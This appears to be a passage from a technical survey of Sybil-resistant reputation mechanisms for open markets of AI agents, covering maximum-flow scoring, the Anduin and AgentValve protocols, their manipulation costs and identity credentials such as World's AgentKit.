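Stannat and colleagues repair the theorem by ruling this out. Under their added condition, parallel-report responsiveness, a participant's score does not fall when someone else also works for the same partner. Suppose the attacker does w units of real work for the observer, then reports that a Sybil has worked for the attacker, which gives the Sybil a score of r. The attacker then makes an identical report about a second Sybil. The first still scores at least r by the new condition, and the second scores the same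 as the first by symmetry. After m such reports, the m Sybils have a total score of at least mr, but the attacker has still done only w units of work, so mr/w grows without limit as m increases. If a score of r is enough for the observer to serve a Sybil, the work the attacker receives also grows without limit.

This is a parallel attack, because each Sybil is linked directly to the attacker. In a serial attack the Sybils form a chain, in which the first claims to have worked for the attacker, the second for the first, and so on. Stannat and colleagues state a similar theorem for serial attacks. If each new Sybil scores at least as well as the one before it and does not reduce earlier scores, the total again grows without limit.

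Requiring both parties to sign each record of work does not prevent either attack. Signatures stop an attacker from inventing a deal with an honest participant, but the attacker holds the keys of all its Sybils and can sign both sides of a deal between them.

### A hundred Sybils behind one link

Maximum flow is vulnerable to the parallel attack. Suppose an attacker does 10 units of real work for the observer, creating one attack edge of capacity 10. It then registers 100 Sybils and reports that each has done 10 units of work for it. All flow to a Sybil has to cross the attack edge, so no Sybil can score more than 10. But the observer calculates the flow to each identity separately and counts the same 10 units of capacity every time, so each Sybil scores 10 and their scores total 1,000.

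Whether this does damage depends on how the observer uses the scores. If it picks only the provider with the highest score, 100 Sybils with scores of 10 cannot beat an honest provider with a score of 12. But suppose the publisher's agent will pay any provider in advance, up to one dollar per point of its score. The 100 Sybils could then collect $1,000 and deliver nothing, after the attacker had done only 10 units of honest work. Lowering a Sybil's score after it cheats would not protect the publisher from the other 99.

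Maximum flow is thus Sybil-proof for each identity, but identities can still exploit it as a group. Seuken and Parkes recommend it, though only as partial protection, mainly because it limits the effect of lies. If an attacker falsely reports that a rival has taken a million units of work from it, the attacker's own contributions limit the damage.

Under a stricter rule, the observer recalculates a candidate's score with each group of up to K identities removed and uses the lowest result. This provably prevents strongly beneficial attacks by K or fewer Sybils, provided that the work an identity has done limits how much its false reports can affect others.

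With K = 1, this rule defeats the 100-Sybil attack as described, because removing the attacker's original identity disconnects all the Sybils. The attacker can respond by splitting its 10 units of real work between two identities and having both vouch for every Sybil. Removing either one still leaves each Sybil with a score of 5, for a total of 500. Raising K makes the attacker divide its work further, but it also denies credit to honest providers whom the observer knows through only K customers. Seuken and Parkes note that if participants meet at random, the chance of having K reports about someone falls exponentially as K increases.

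### Capping what the whole group can gain

Stannat and colleagues instead look for conditions that limit the group's total score. The most important is the parallel-report bound. Suppose an attacker has m Sybils side by side, and let R₁ be the score that the one with the largest claimed amount of work would have if it were the only Sybil. The bound requires that

R(s₁) + R(s₂) + … + R(sₘ) ≤ R₁.

In the example, one Sybil alone would score 10, so 100 Sybils can score at most 10 in total, or at most 0.1 each if they all claim the same amount of work. Registering more Sybils doesn't raise the limit on their total.

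Mechanisms based on random walks often satisfy this bound. In a random walk, a token starts at the observer and repeatedly follows a link chosen at random. Each participant's score depends on how often the token visits them. When the token reaches the attacker, it can move to only one Sybil at a time, so the Sybils have to share its visits.

Resisting fake identities this way also gives some honest participants lower scores than they deserve. If the attacker were instead an honest agency that had hired 100 honest translators, each of whom did 10 units of good work for it, an observer that knows only the agency would see exactly the same network. Each translator would therefore also score at most 0.1, while a translator who was the agency's only supplier could have scored 10 for the same work. Honest newcomers, who already bear much of the harm caused by easily created identities, are likely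 to suffer most, because they have few other links through which an observer could find them. Stannat and colleagues accept that this weakens a mechanism's ability to encourage cooperation.

Their resistance theorem needs several other conditions as well:

- Path-responsiveness: a participant has a positive score only if a chain of dealings connects it to the observer. An attacker therefore has to do some real work before its Sybils can score anything.
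- Convergence of serial reports: the scores along a chain of Sybils add up to a finite total, however long the chain. If the first Sybil scored 5 and each later one scored half as much as the one before, the total would stay below 10.
- Multiple-path response bound: a participant that the observer can reach by several paths scores no more than the total it would get if it were split into separate identities, one for each path.
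- Bounded transitive trust: trust passes along a chain of dealings, but a score that depends on one chain cannot exceed the weakest assessment in that chain. With several chains, the limit is the sum of their weakest assessments.

The proof also uses a serial-report bound that the theorem does not list. Under this bound, a second Sybil in a chain cannot score more than the first would have scored if the chain had ended with it. Stannat and colleagues first show that the total score stays finite when Sybils form a tree, which combines parallel and serial attacks. They then use the conditions on multiple paths and transitive trust to show that any other arrangement gains at most a constant multiple of what a tree can.

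Limiting scores does not necessarily limit what an attacker obtains with them. In personalised PageRank, a random-walk score that starts from the observer, no score can exceed 1, but an attacker can still extract far more work than it contributed. It adds a single Sybil and creates two very strong links between itself and the Sybil, one in each direction. The random walk then moves back and forth between the two identities, which raises both scores enough to obtain the extra work. The theorem's guarantee therefore extends to work only for mechanisms in which a bounded ratio of scores guarantees a bounded ratio of work, and personalised PageRank is not one of them.

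Stokkink and colleagues set out axioms for reputation without a central authority and find that honest participants could not do any work under a model strict enough to leave attackers no opening. Reputation has to start from nothing, so somebody must take a risk on a participant that has not yet earned any. One relaxation they describe is to give well-known identities some credit at the start.

Resistance as Stannat and colleagues define it is also a modest guarantee. It keeps the ratio of work taken to work contributed finite, but an attacker can still gain from creating Sybils. In the 100-Sybil example, a mechanism that satisfied the parallel-report bound could still give the attacker's original identity a score of 10 and its Sybils another 10 between them, twice what the attacker earned. A mechanism that let attackers take 1,000 units of work for every unit they contributed would also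 count as resistant. Stannat and colleagues defend the definition by arguing that an attacker who wants unlimited work must also contribute unlimited work, and they leave a fixed limit on the ratio to future research.

Some useless mechanisms also satisfy every condition. If everyone's score is always zero, Sybils gain nothing, but honest work also goes unrewarded. Stannat and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that any reasonable mechanism will encourage cooperation, which their conditions do not guarantee.

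## Defences for open markets of AI agents

Two protocols published in late 2026 apply maximum flow to payments between AI agents. Anduin ranks providers for a buyer, and AgentValve limits how much honest agents can lose to cheats. Other designers instead try to tie each agent's identity to a person or organisation that can answer for it.

### Rating providers by who pays them

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses payments that agents have already made through x402 to rate providers, so nobody has to write a review or obtain a credential. The work was done at Circle, which issues the digital dollar that most x402 buyers use.

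Suppose the publisher's agent has never used provider C but regularly pays provider A. Anduin looks for other buyers that have paid both A and C. Each route runs from the publisher to A, then to one of those buyers, then to C. A link's capacity is the amount one end has paid the other over the past 90 days.

Suppose the publisher has paid A $4, one other buyer has paid A and C $8 each, and another has paid them $1 each. Maximum flow gives C a rating of 4, because all the flow has to pass through the publisher's $4 link to A. Many providers reach the same ceiling, and in tests this produced ties for 78% of buyers. Ramji and colleagues therefore add two looser versions. The summed version calculates the flow through each of the other buyers separately and adds the results, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. The amplified version multiplies the capacity of the publisher's link by the number of buyers that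 have paid both A and C. Here there are two, so the capacity becomes $8 and C's rating is 8.

Suppose the owner of the dishonest translation service wants a high rating. Its Sybils can pay the service any amount and lose only transaction fees, because the money returns to the owner. But a route from the publisher must also pass from A to a Sybil, and that link can carry no more than the Sybil has paid A. If the Sybils have paid $20 in total to A and the publisher's other providers, the service's rating cannot exceed 20, however many Sybils there are. Ramji and colleagues prove this limit for all three versions.

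The proof assumes that no honest buyer has paid the attacker, on the grounds that such a payment would reflect genuine service. But cheated buyers also pay, and Anduin can detect only the payment, so the publisher's payment for unusable text would raise the cheat's rating among other buyers that use A. Repeat purchases would be better evidence of satisfaction, but 51% of the buyer–provider pairs in the data had only one payment between them.

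### What first place costs

Ramji and colleagues collected 66 million x402 payments from 157 days between March and August 2026, which totalled only $6.1 million and had a median of one cent. They calculated ratings from the 90 days before 21 June, then checked which new provider each buyer paid in the following 30 days. Only 813 of the 136,646 buyers returned and chose a new provider that suited the test. These buyers had spent a total of $41,331.

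For each rating rule, the team also calculated the minimum an attacker would have to spend to put a dishonest provider at a given position on all 813 buyers' lists. The table compares Anduin with two simpler rules. One counts all the buyers a provider has had. The other, a form of collaborative filtering, counts only buyers that have a provider in common with the buyer asking.

| Rating rule | Buyers whose actual next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-ten place | Cost of a top-25 place |
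|---|---|---|---|---|
| All buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 | $310 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $100 | $50 |
| Anduin, maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 | $898 |
| Anduin, summed | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 | $494 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 | $554 |

The lists averaged 381 candidates, so ranking the one the buyer chose first for 23% of buyers is far better than chance. Collaborative filtering does equally well, but the amplified version makes manipulation more expensive. Manipulating a candidate into first place costs 23 times as much as under collaborative filtering, and into the top ten about 11 times as much. The accuracy figures measure only whether a rule predicted the buyer's choice, and some buyers may have chosen badly.

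The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent, but the most valuable buyers are much cheaper to target relative to their spending. The largest had spent $12,612, and first place on its list costs $291, or 2.3% of that. An attacker only has to outscore the best honest candidate on a buyer's list, and that candidate's score can be low even when the buyer spends heavily. The top 79 buyers accounted for 91% of the spending, and taking first place on all their lists costs $5,490, or 15% of what they had spent. Whether such an attack would be profitable depends on how much a buyer would spend with the provider at the top of its list, which Ramji and colleagues did not measure.

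### Payments that cost the attacker little

These prices count every payment to an outsider as a pure loss, but x402 payments buy web services that an attacker may want or be able to resell. A company that already spends a few hundred dollars with the right providers could make the same purchases through Sybils and gain a high rating for little more than the fees.

One set of payments can also promote many providers, because Anduin rates each candidate separately. An attacker that has bought first place can register ten more providers and have the same Sybils pay them all, again paying only the fees. If the publisher drops the first provider after a bad translation, another with the same rating takes its place. Anduin limits each identity's score but not what the identities can collect together. The same weakness let 100 Sybils share one attack edge.

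Anduin's other main assumption is that the buyer's existing providers are honest. Suppose the attacker also runs a cheap, reliable weather service, and the publisher has paid it $1. The Sybils' payments to the weather service then return to the attacker. If 100 Sybils each pay $1 to the weather service and $1 to the translation service, the summed and amplified versions both give the translation service a rating of 100. The attack costs about $3.40 at the average fee that Ramji and colleagues use. Plain maximum flow would give the translation service a rating of only 1, because the publisher's own link can carry no more.

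The amplified version therefore loses its protection once the attacker becomes a supplier, although it was the most expensive version to defeat in the tests. Ramji and colleagues did not simulate this attack. Many attackers could become suppliers in a market where the median payment is one cent.

Anduin also cannot help a buyer that has not yet paid anyone, so Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a curated list. New providers have no rating until a suitable buyer tries them.

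### Limiting what trust can authorise

AgentValve is designed to prevent many Sybils from drawing on the same trust. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from Bazaar, a 2011 system by Post, Shah and Mislove for online marketplaces with a central operator. Bazaar checked whether enough trust connected a buyer to a seller to cover a proposed purchase, set that trust aside during the sale, and removed it if the buyer reported fraud. AgentValve does this with a smart contract instead of an operator.

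Suppose the publisher trusts provider B for up to $20, and B trusts C for up to $10. When the publisher pays C $5, the contract transfers the money and reserves $5 of capacity on both links, so no other payment can use it. What happens next depends on the publisher's feedback:

- Positive feedback releases the reserved capacity and creates a new $5 link from the publisher directly to C.
- Neutral feedback, or silence until a deadline, releases the capacity and does nothing else.
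- Negative feedback permanently removes $5 from both links.

In the earlier example, 100 Sybils behind an attack edge of 10 could collect $1,000. Under AgentValve, a $10 payment to one Sybil reserves the whole edge, and a complaint then removes it, so the publisher loses only $10.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a network of 1,055 participants that they built from Ethereum transactions. They marked five parts of the network as hostile and attached up to 10,000 Sybils to each. When spending limits grew with each provider's positive feedback or reported sales, 10,000 Sybils could receive 10,000 times as much as one. Under AgentValve, the total did not change with the number of Sybils. The theorem about cuts predicts this, so the test confirms the calculation but is little evidence of how attackers would adapt.

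The limit covers losses at one moment, so an attacker can exceed it over time. It could do ten honest $1 jobs to earn a $10 link from the publisher, then cheat for $10. If a buyer fails to notice a bad translation before the deadline, the capacity returns and the attacker can use it again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

The rules also discourage complaints. In the example, a complaint about C reduces the publisher's capacity to pay through B, even if B has always been honest. The publisher also pays a transaction fee of between one and six cents. If it doesn't complain, it gets all its capacity back.

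A malicious buyer can also destroy trust between honest agents by paying one of its own Sybils along a path through them and then making a false complaint. Zhang and colleagues prove that for each dollar the attacker has paid to honest agents, it can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of this trust, where H is the maximum number of links in a path. If the maximum is six, that is $5. As with Anduin, the attacker may have received something useful for its dollar. It can also leave the payment unrated, which locks the capacity until the deadline, and then do the same again. Zhang and colleagues leave a full remedy for this to future work.

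### Gatekeepers, blocked payments and fees

AgentValve's network of trust starts from a set of "TrustRoots", participants that everyone assumes are honest. A new provider can buy a link from one of them by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity, so it pays $5 to be able to accept a first $5 job. The fee stops attackers from getting starting capacity for free, but honest newcomers have to pay the same amount.

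New buyers make their first payment through a root, without needing any trust of their own. A dishonest root's owner could build large links from it to Sybils at little cost and direct new buyers to them, and the proven limit on losses would no longer hold. So although AgentValve has no central operator approving payments, someone still has to choose the roots well.

The protocol also blocks many honest payments when the network is sparse. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments between participants in the Ethereum network, and only 50 went through even with the loosest limits on routes. Of the 50 that failed, 44 did so because no combination of paths had enough capacity. Nearly all payments succeeded on denser artificial networks that allowed several long paths. Real buyers may do better than the Ethereum test suggests, because 87% of the transfers in the data went to someone the sender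 had paid before, and a satisfied buyer gains a direct link to the seller.

On such a direct link, the contract's fee is about $0.04 to $0.21 at Ethereum's prices, or 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment of one cent. A path of eight links would cost roughly $0.11 to $0.56, plus the fee for feedback. A cheaper blockchain would reduce these fees. A market could also use AgentValve only for larger purchases, since a 21-cent fee is reasonable for protecting a $50 translation but not a one-cent search.

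### Tying agents to people

Both protocols let a principal hold any number of identities. The alternative is to make those identities traceable to the principal. Reid and colleagues recommend combining proof of personhood, which gives each human principal at most one root credential, with principal binding, which connects every agent to its principal. Others can then see when several agents have the same principal, and a reputation system could count the forty perfect ratings from the translation provider's owner as one, or ignore them.

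Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for AI systems in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), and Adler and colleagues argued for proof of personhood in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). The technical parts now exist as standards, including verifiable credentials, which are statements that an issuer signs and anyone can check.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that proof of personhood does not carry over to AI agents, because an agent has no body to scan and its owner can copy it at almost no cost. This is a good reason not to count agents as if they were people, but it matters less if the aim is to count the people behind them, as at least one company already does.

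World, an identity company that Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises to check that each registers only once. Its AgentKit software, launched in March 2026, lets an agent prove that a verified person stands behind it. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* describes a trial in which agents bought 500 hats, limited to one per person. Running extra agents did not get anyone a second hat. The search company Exa uses the same system to ration free searches. According to Exa's *What is AgentKit?*, two agents with the same owner share one allowance, while an unregistered agent can pay instead. Browserbase, which rents out web browsers to agents, requires x402 customers to provide the proof before they can use browsers that websites' bot filters recognise.

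Financial companies are trying similar tools. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World's new products for banks include agent verification. *Proof, Superfluid test reusable identity for AI-agent wallet* (Jadhav, 2026) describes another trial, which lets agents present a reusable identity credential when they propose a transaction.

These services use identity to ration a benefit or authorise an action, which is easier than judging quality. A verified person can still sell unusable translations, and Ramji and colleagues object to replacing ratings with credentials for the same reason. A credential can make ratings more informative by exposing self-praise and stopping a cheat from escaping its record under a new name, but somebody still has to report whether the translation was any good.

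One credential per person also fits companies poorly. A company with a thousand employees could ask each of them to verify an agent, and the agents would then appear to have a thousand independent principals.

### What credentials cost

Principal binding works by revealing that two agents have the same owner, so it also lets others link that owner's activities. A seller might learn that the agent asking about a medical condition and the agent looking for a job belong to one person, without learning the person's name. Using a different identifier in each marketplace would prevent this, but a cheat expelled from one marketplace could then start over in another.

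Many honest people have no credential. World had verified over 17 million people, about 0.2% of the world's population, by early 2026, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that the company has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up. Some people could not easily sign up even if they wanted to. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it* lists Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea among the places that have banned World or taken regulatory action against it. A market that required World's credential would exclude people who lack it, and a market that made it optional would still have to decide how to treat them.

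Everyone who relies on a credential also depends on its issuer to keep out duplicates. In 2023, Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* relayed a report that fraudsters were offering iris scans from Cambodia for less than $30. It was unclear whether the scans were genuine or had worked. The company, then called Worldcoin, denied having a problem with black-market scans but said it had found several hundred cases of fraud. ForkLog reports that the company also conceded that its precautions did not fully prevent people from evading its limit of one proof per person.

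Even an imperfect credential would greatly raise an attacker's costs. At $30 each, forty verified identities would cost $1,200, while forty ratings from ordinary wallets on Base cost about 11 cents. The higher cost would deter someone selling one-cent searches, but perhaps not someone hoping to win large contracts.

It is also unclear who would issue credentials to agents in an open market. Reid and colleagues point out that commercial platforms can identify their own agents but have no incentive to do so for agents that people run themselves. They compare the gap to one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by giving out free security certificates automatically, but agents have no equivalent service.

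Withdrawing a credential is difficult too, because the issuer may not know everyone who relies on it. Current systems make credentials expire quickly, which suits short tasks better than agents that run for months. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes stricter rules under which nobody could register an agent whose ownership is ambiguous. An agent that lost contact with its principal would lose its authority when its credential expired or it had gone too long without checking in. Participants that enforce these rules would then refuse to deal with the agent, but an open market also includes participants that do not enforce them.

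### Has anyone deployed a system that works?

In August 2026, Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute set two requirements for reputation systems in open markets. A system must resist Sybils, which they think requires identity infrastructure. It must also correct for agents' tendency to pass on more praise than criticism, by rewarding negative reports and remaining open to audit. They judged that no deployed system met either requirement.

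Neither Anduin nor AgentValve changes that assessment. Ramji and colleagues tested Anduin on past payments, and Zhang and colleagues ran AgentValve on a local copy of Ethereum's software. Neither design meets the requirement on negative reports either, since Anduin cannot record complaints and AgentValve makes complaining costly. AgentKit is in public use but does not rate anyone. The ERC-8004 registries collect ratings but neither limit identities nor reward criticism.

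A market could combine these parts, for example by counting ratings once per verified person and capping payments to each principal. Reid and colleagues argue that a system meeting both requirements would need agreement across platforms, which no single operator can bring about. They suggest a government-funded standards body for the identity infrastructure, but found that none had taken on the task.
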